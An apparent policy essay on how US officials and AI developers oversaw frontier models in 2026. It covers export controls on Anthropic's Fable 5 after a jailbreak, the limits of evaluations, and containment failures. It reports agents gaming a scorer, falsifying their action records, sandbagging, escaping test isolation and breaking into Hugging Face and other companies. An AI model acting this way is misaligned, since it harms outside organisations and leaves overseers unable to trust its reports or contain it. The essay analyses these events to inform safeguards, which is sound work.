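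The NSA is a sensible choice to test hacking abilities because it knows how real attacks work, but a less natural one to decide which commercial products need special treatment. Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to be especially reluctant to hand unreleased models to an American spy agency.

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, which had previously been public, according to Transformer. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that outside researchers and businesses also need CAISI's findings. For example, CAISI had warned them about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

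The restriction either had exceptions or did not last. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. But the public knows that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic said so. Anthropic's account may be accurate, but people shouldn't have to learn a regulator's opinion from the company under review.

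AISI has shown that a government tester can publish useful findings without helping hackers. In 2026 it reported that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A legislator could use these figures to judge how long restricting a closed model might delay the spread of its hacking abilities.

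The American government could handle its benchmark as exam boards handle exams, keeping the questions secret but publishing the syllabus, the pass mark and the results. The NSA could publish the kinds of ability it tests for, the level that triggers a review and, once any flaws are fixed, a summary of each result. Without this information, nobody outside government can tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was not tested at all.

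### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had the government's approval to release Fable 5, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak his researchers had found while speaking to White House officials about another subject, and that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to the article's sources, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

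The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off by 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. American export law treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The department relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which an export control expert told Reuters it had never used before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was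 on "very shaky legal ground".

Officials gave several reasons for the controls, either publicly or through unnamed sources. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported two that did not come from the letter:

| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards | Officials, in conversations with Anthropic | Amazon documented a jailbreak, but Anthropic says other models could do the same things without one |
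| Military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models | Lutnick, in his letter | This is a risk with any powerful model on general sale |
| A group linked to China had already used Mythos | A person familiar with the matter | No public evidence, and Anthropic says officials did not raise it during the talks |
| Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak | David Sacks, an adviser to Trump | Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, and someone familiar with the company says the warning came without notice |

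These reasons are compatible, since a flaw in Fable's safeguards would matter more if officials already suspected that China was trying to use the model. But the jailbreak explanation fits the outcome best, because Anthropic's main technical change before the government lifted the controls was a new filter against the jailbreak. That filter would do little to stop a Chinese group from getting access to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

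The government lifted the last of the controls after 18 days. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. Anthropic therefore still had obligations to the government after the dispute, although no statute or published rule had imposed them.

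In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Yet the only publicly known CAISI verdict is the favourable one that Anthropic reported. A strong set of safeguards can still have one serious flaw, but the government has not published an analysis that would explain the difference between that verdict and the decision.

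Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a private letter telling a company that it needs a licence. This shortcut is useful when a shipment is about to leave a port, but it is much harder to justify for a product with a huge number of users, since a second opinion might have taken only a few hours.

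### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

Some people in the industry saw the controls as political revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic is challenging it in court. Sacks had also called the company "woke" and accused it of regulatory capture (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

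There is also evidence of a real security concern. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

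The government also asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, to restrict a model, and in June the company limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request came before a full release, whereas Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, after launching its product. Anthropic had also spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and a critic quoted by Kahn thought the government had simply believed it.

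The evidence neither shows nor rules out that the government acted out of revenge. Sacks denies that the earlier disputes played any part. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether he was seeing a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A published standard and a written explanation would have made it much easier to tell, and would have protected the government if its motives were good.

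### The Cato Institute's argument

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that the government has set many expectations for AI companies but few limits on itself. No law specifies which agency decides whether a company has broken its promises, what counts as breaking them or how the company can appeal. The institute describes export controls imposed on a leading AI company earlier in the year "with little to no justification", though it does not name Anthropic.

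Its main concern is jawboning, in which officials use threats to get something they have no legal power to demand. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Kessler similarly told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review. A company that receives such a warning may agree to almost anything, and the public may never learn what it agreed to.

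The institute then raises the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. People use AI models to write, argue and find information. A president who thought a company's model was too "woke" could call it a security risk and use export controls to keep it off the market. The institute says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also intends to act against AI companies if it considers a model's ideological bias a deceptive practice.

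This argument is strongest when officials object to a model's opinions. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the government dislikes. The argument is weaker when officials object to a model's help with hacking. American courts have treated published computer code as speech, but in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Governments could probably defend a rule against releasing models that can break into hospital computers in a similar way. It is harder to judge a case where an official dislikes a company's politics and gives hacking as the reason for blocking its model.

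A company can turn to the courts, as Anthropic did when it sued over the Pentagon's label, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it concludes otherwise. Still, the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like Lutnick's from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company could bring a constitutional claim, but it would have to argue that officials had violated its rights, not just that they had misjudged the model.

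### What a statute would change

People who want the government to have the power to block models can accept much of this criticism. They reply that officials already have the power in practice, and that a good statute would limit it. Anthropic called for such a statute in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The events of June show what three common legal protections might have done:

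1. **A threshold.** Suppose the law allowed officials to block a model only if it gave attackers significantly more help than existing models. The Commerce Department would then have had to compare Fable 5 with its competitors. If Anthropic is right that the other models it tried could do the same things, this jailbreak could not have justified an order against Fable 5 alone.
2. **Written reasons.** Anthropic had to guess which danger the government had in mind. With a specific explanation, it could have fixed the problem or challenged the evidence, and Congress could have checked whether the reason changed later.
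3. **An appeal.** A judge with a security clearance could have examined the classified evidence within days. Officials who expect a judge to read their evidence also have a reason to collect it before they act.

These protections need to cover every power that officials might use for the same purpose. If Congress created a fair procedure but left export controls unchanged, an official could avoid the procedure by writing another private letter. House Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the restrictions, according to the Office of Representative Sam Liccardo.

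Even a good statute can't remove the danger completely. An unfriendly administration could apply a clear threshold strictly to one company and leniently to another, cancel a company's contracts or begin an investigation. The Pentagon's label also had a basis in statute, but officials still used it against an American company for the first time. A new power to block models would also outlast the officials who first held it, which is a good reason to make it narrow and require Congress to renew it every few years. But leaving the law as it is would keep all the dangers that the Cato Institute describes.

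### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration is studying what the government's role should be. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, its three vice chairs are Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

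The task force's report will also consider what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The group has promised to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

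The group's charter suggests that it will not propose a powerful regulator. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group will treat industry as the main manager of AI risks. It will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". This could produce a useful system for reporting incidents. But the Cato Institute's main complaint is about the government's existing powers, so a report that stayed within them would not address it.

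The group's membership is another reason for doubt. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, are members, and both took part in the June dispute. Sacks, an outside participant, publicly defended the export controls. Ferguson helps lead a group that relies on AI companies to cooperate, while his agency is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The group's members would be partly reviewing their own decisions, though that doesn't make their advice wrong. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he may value America's lead over slower testing.

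The group can continue beyond 120 days, or the government can give its work to a permanent agency. The choice of agency would matter a great deal because CAISI has technical experts but little influence, while Clayton's office is influential but works mostly in secret.

### Lobbying and public trust

AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation, and both sides are spending heavily to influence these rules. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Albergotti reports that Anthropic has also lobbied against the administration's attempts to override state AI laws.

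These sums don't show how much influence the money bought. The June order is better evidence that industry concerns had an effect. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Trump refused to sign the draft with the 90-day review because he worried it would hold back innovation, and that he signed the 30-day version less than two weeks later.

Private access to officials may matter more than formal lobbying. Jassy told Treasury Secretary Bessent about a problem the same day he mentioned it to the White House, and an order followed a day later. He may have been right to report it, and Amazon had little reason to want Anthropic's products withdrawn, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and few outside researchers could have reached Bessent so quickly. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and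 business leaders. A public log of companies' contacts with the officials who review models would make such influence easier to see.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew asked these questions before the export controls and the attack on Hugging Face, so opinion may have changed. Still, the results suggest that moving the decision from companies to officials would not reassure most people unless they also had some way to check what the officials had done.

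## What tests before release can show, and at which stage they should come

Whoever has the final say over a model, whether a company, an official or a licensed evaluator, will rely heavily on tests. Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. A check at release would also have come too late to stop the models that broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing in 2026.

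### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. The score depends on the model, its instructions, its tools, how long it may work and how the testers mark its answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test that measured how often a model would break into the computers around it. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold, so the same model could look reckless or well behaved depending on the test setup.

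If a model completes a dangerous task, it almost certainly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The model may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still developing advanced tests for.

Testers are also few compared with a model's eventual users. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a warning that "no small team" can draw out a model's full abilities the way the internet will after release, so developers should set thresholds with a margin. For example, a developer that fears a model could plan a whole cyberattack might strengthen its safeguards once the model can do half the steps.

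Even a long run of failures leaves some doubt. Suppose testers make *n* attempts to get past a model's safeguards, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The highest value of *p* that still fits this result at the usual 95% level comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If users then made a million similar attempts, about 1,000 could succeed. The real uncertainty is larger, because criminals may try methods that the testers did not think of.

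A score can also be too high. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents found the expected answers by cheating, and OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how they had found them, so a high score could have reflected skill at cheating more than at the task.

The hardest tasks in a test also limit what it can measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the test cannot distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had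 already reached at least that level.

Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to prepare. If three experts each completed 50 tasks of 100 hours to establish how long the tasks take people, they would spend 15,000 hours in total, more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A law that used such a score as its threshold could become impossible to apply to the strongest models, which it most needs to cover.

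Testers also need access to the models, which governments can block. The Trump administration barred American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models and lifted the ban only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. Suppose it would take a forbidden action in 5% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see the action in only 1% of tests (5% × 0.2), and in none if the model recognises every test.

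OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A common way to track recognition is to read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so this method gives only a minimum count of such cases. The guidelines also advise developers to hide the chain of thought from the automatic graders that reward a model. If a grader penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it.

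The July incident provides recent figures on how closely models study their tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 1,000 transcripts of OpenAI's agents. At least 20% of the agents considered tampering with the record of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents succeeded in falsifying small passages. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. They misunderstood how the scorer worked, so their efforts gained them nothing.

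These figures show that testers cannot always trust a transcript, especially one that an agent might be able to alter, but they do not measure how often a model hides a dangerous ability from its testers. More encouragingly, the agents made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, so investigators could learn a lot about why they acted as they did. Developers will lose that advantage if later models reason without writing down their steps.

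### The incidents of 2026

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the exercises, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate, but they found ways to get online and to communicate. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs.

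The agents escaped again within days. They broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and then into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and many passwords and keys. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible.

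OpenAI had software that scans models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a reasonable argument for monitoring every test, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

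Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. Over 90% of the agents on the board at the height of the attack took part, although some refused.

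OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation, and the investigators did not assess its safeguards, how far the break-in went or whether the repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but it does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

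METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. This would be the best way to tell a cause from a coincidence, but it could require expensive retraining.

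OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had escaped, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies, the earliest in April. A testing partner had accidentally left its environment connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and the code reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the three companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

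Three cases in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, testers who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. The rate in runs with an accidental internet connection must have been higher, because a properly isolated model could not have reached anyone. Even so, developers who have not searched their old records cannot assume that their models never escaped.

Less detail is public about the other companies' incidents. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar testing error. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got past the limits of its test environment and copied answers from the internet,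 though InfoCom does not report that it broke into another organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute also had a serious accident, so the problem extends beyond companies rushing to sell a product.

### Does harm before release justify earlier checks?

The model that did most of the damage in July was for internal research only, so a law meant to prevent this kind of harm has to regulate training, testing or internal use.

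The incidents do not necessarily justify stopping training until an official approves it. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter of October, considers them mainly engineering failures, not evidence of existential danger. He has a good case about the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, where somebody left open a connection that should have been closed. Competent inspectors could have found the mistake in the test environment without judging how dangerous the model was.

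The incident at OpenAI is harder to explain this way, because the company had tested its isolated environment and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. It is difficult to use software to contain a model that is good at finding software flaws, so developers also need to monitor the model's behaviour and train it not to attack its surroundings.

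The tests themselves contributed to the danger. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they kept looking for ways to succeed. More tests earlier could cause more accidents unless developers first remove broken tasks and let models report, without penalty, that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report impossible tasks.

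Early checks also have to look at different things from late ones. Before training starts, there is no new model to test, so inspectors can examine how well the computers are isolated, what the monitoring covers and how the previous model behaved. During training, they can test intermediate versions. This could have helped in 2026. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and probing of its systems had both increased during a training run for the model behind the attack, and anyone measuring these trends at the time would have had a reason to stop the run.

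METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The documents companies write to comply with the law can be narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A developer could follow a document like this in full and still train a dangerous research model under weak controls.

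### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a kind of structured argument that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about whether to develop a system.

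A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a training run, it might look like this:

1. **Main claim.** The agents in this run will not cause serious harm outside their test environment.
2. **Containment.** They cannot reach the internet or other parts of the company's network. The evidence is that strong models and human experts tried to break out and failed.
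3. **Monitoring.** If they do get out, staff will find out quickly. The evidence is how often the monitors caught staged escapes.
4. **Response.** Someone can stop the run before the agents do much damage. The evidence is timed drills.

Writing the argument down helps reviewers find what is missing. A reviewer in early July could have asked what evidence supported the claim about monitoring and would have learned that the monitors were not running, though the reviewer might not have discovered the unknown flaws in OpenAI's isolation.

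The argument can still fail if its parts depend on one another. Suppose agents escape in 10% of runs and the monitors miss 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, agents will escape unnoticed in 1% of runs (0.1 × 0.1). But if half of the escapes also let agents disable the monitors, they will do so in 5.5% of runs (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). This could happen in practice, since the agents in July took control of an OpenAI cluster and looked for ways to change their records. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

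The response also has to be fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for up to an hour. At their average rate in July, the agents would have exchanged more than 500 messages and files in that time. The guidelines recommend stopping a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by a deadline.

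IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news article, reports that several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. The safety case and any incident would also count in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run. IT之家 later reported that by November OpenAI had built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

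These vetoes would create a release gate during training. But everyone who holds one works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining, internal deployment or release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft makers can learn from decades of failures in similar designs, while each new AI model may behave in ways its predecessors did not.

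Two months later, OpenAI proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond agreed levels of capability, and the first level would depend on whether they could reliably monitor their models (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The company suggested measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means the model predicts text better.

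Perplexity's advantage is that developers can measure it during pretraining, before they give a model any tools. However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It could bind a developer that wanted to continue only if an outside body had access to each company's models.

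### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators. They made three recommendations, which FinanzNachrichten's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes:

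1. Organisations should immediately adopt strong containment and "initially default to air gapping" these models, which means disconnecting them from outside networks.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to develop standards for giving models more access safely.
3. Developers should report security incidents involving containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

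David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that models "breaking containment during testing was a concern" (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). An air gap addresses this concern by leaving test computers with no physical route to the internet. With one in place, the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta could not have led to a break-in. OpenAI now trains its own frontier models without live internet access.

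Agents often need software from the internet, so a developer who disconnected them would have to copy it in advance, and some realistic tests would become harder to run. Disconnection would not by itself have kept OpenAI's agents out of the rest of its internal network. The letter also covers organisations that deploy these models, but a coding assistant with no network connection would be useless for much of its work. The scientists accept that some models will stay connected, and say their permissions should reflect how poorly anyone can predict their behaviour. It would be reasonable to make disconnection the default for training and hacking tests, where the models have the fewest safeguards, and to regulate the permissions of products separately.

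The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act requires incident reports, but it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so her claim is weak for an internal research model like the one in July. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would cover testing, release and incident reports, which is closer to what the scientists want.

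The reporting requirement may be the letter's most useful idea, and it would burden developers less than disconnection. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, three months after the first Claude model had broken out. If OpenAI had reported the strange behaviour it saw in late May to a common registry, other developers might have started looking in June. A registry should accept confidential reports at first, so that victims can repair the flaws before criminals read about them.

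### Releases that can and cannot be reversed

No test before release will find every problem, so what a developer can do about problems discovered later matters. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 100,000 attempts. Testers who make 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If the developer then releases the model to a limited group whose members make a million attempts, the jailbreak will work about ten times.

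With a staged release, the developer may notice one of those ten cases and change its filters before more people get access. Anthropic needed only hours to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June. With an open-weight release, the same discovery comes too late, so the last check before publishing the weights needs a much larger margin for error.

A staged release also has weaknesses. Carefully chosen partners have little reason to misuse a model, so the early stages may reveal its mistakes but not what a criminal could do with it. The developer also has to watch for misuse, because an attacker who found a jailbreak would keep quiet about it, unlike the researchers who told people about the one in Fable 5. Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done, such as giving someone instructions for a weapon.

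Supporters of open weights reply, in a letter quoted by Willison, that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". In the summer of 2026, for example, nobody outside OpenAI could have examined its research model before it attacked Hugging Face. Openness would let more people look for such problems. But finding a flaw is most useful when someone can correct every copy, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

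Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers should examine the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away and good tools added. If it is still no more dangerous than models already available, its filters hardly matter. If it is much more dangerous, the developer can offer it through its own servers first and publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare.

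### What a check at each stage can catch

| Stage of the check | What testers can examine | Risks it can catch | Risks it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Isolation, monitoring, protection of the weights and the previous model's behaviour | Escapes through careless connections; theft of the weights; a developer that cannot control its current model | Abilities that the new model gains unexpectedly |
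| During training | Intermediate versions of the model and records of what its agents do | Growing habits of cheating, secret communication and attempts to escape | Behaviour that appears only when the model has wider access |
| Before internal deployment | The model's permissions and its conduct in realistic company work | Sabotage, leaks of company data and other unauthorised actions by the model | Misuse by strangers |
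| Before staged release | The finished model with its filters | Known dangerous abilities and common jailbreaks | Rare jailbreaks; dangers the model hides during tests; harm during training |
| After staged release | How people really use the model | Rare jailbreaks and new kinds of misuse, while the developer can still respond | Harm that happens too fast or that nobody can undo |
| Before publishing weights | The model without refusals or filters | Dangerous abilities that testers can draw out with the tools of the day | Abilities that other people add later |
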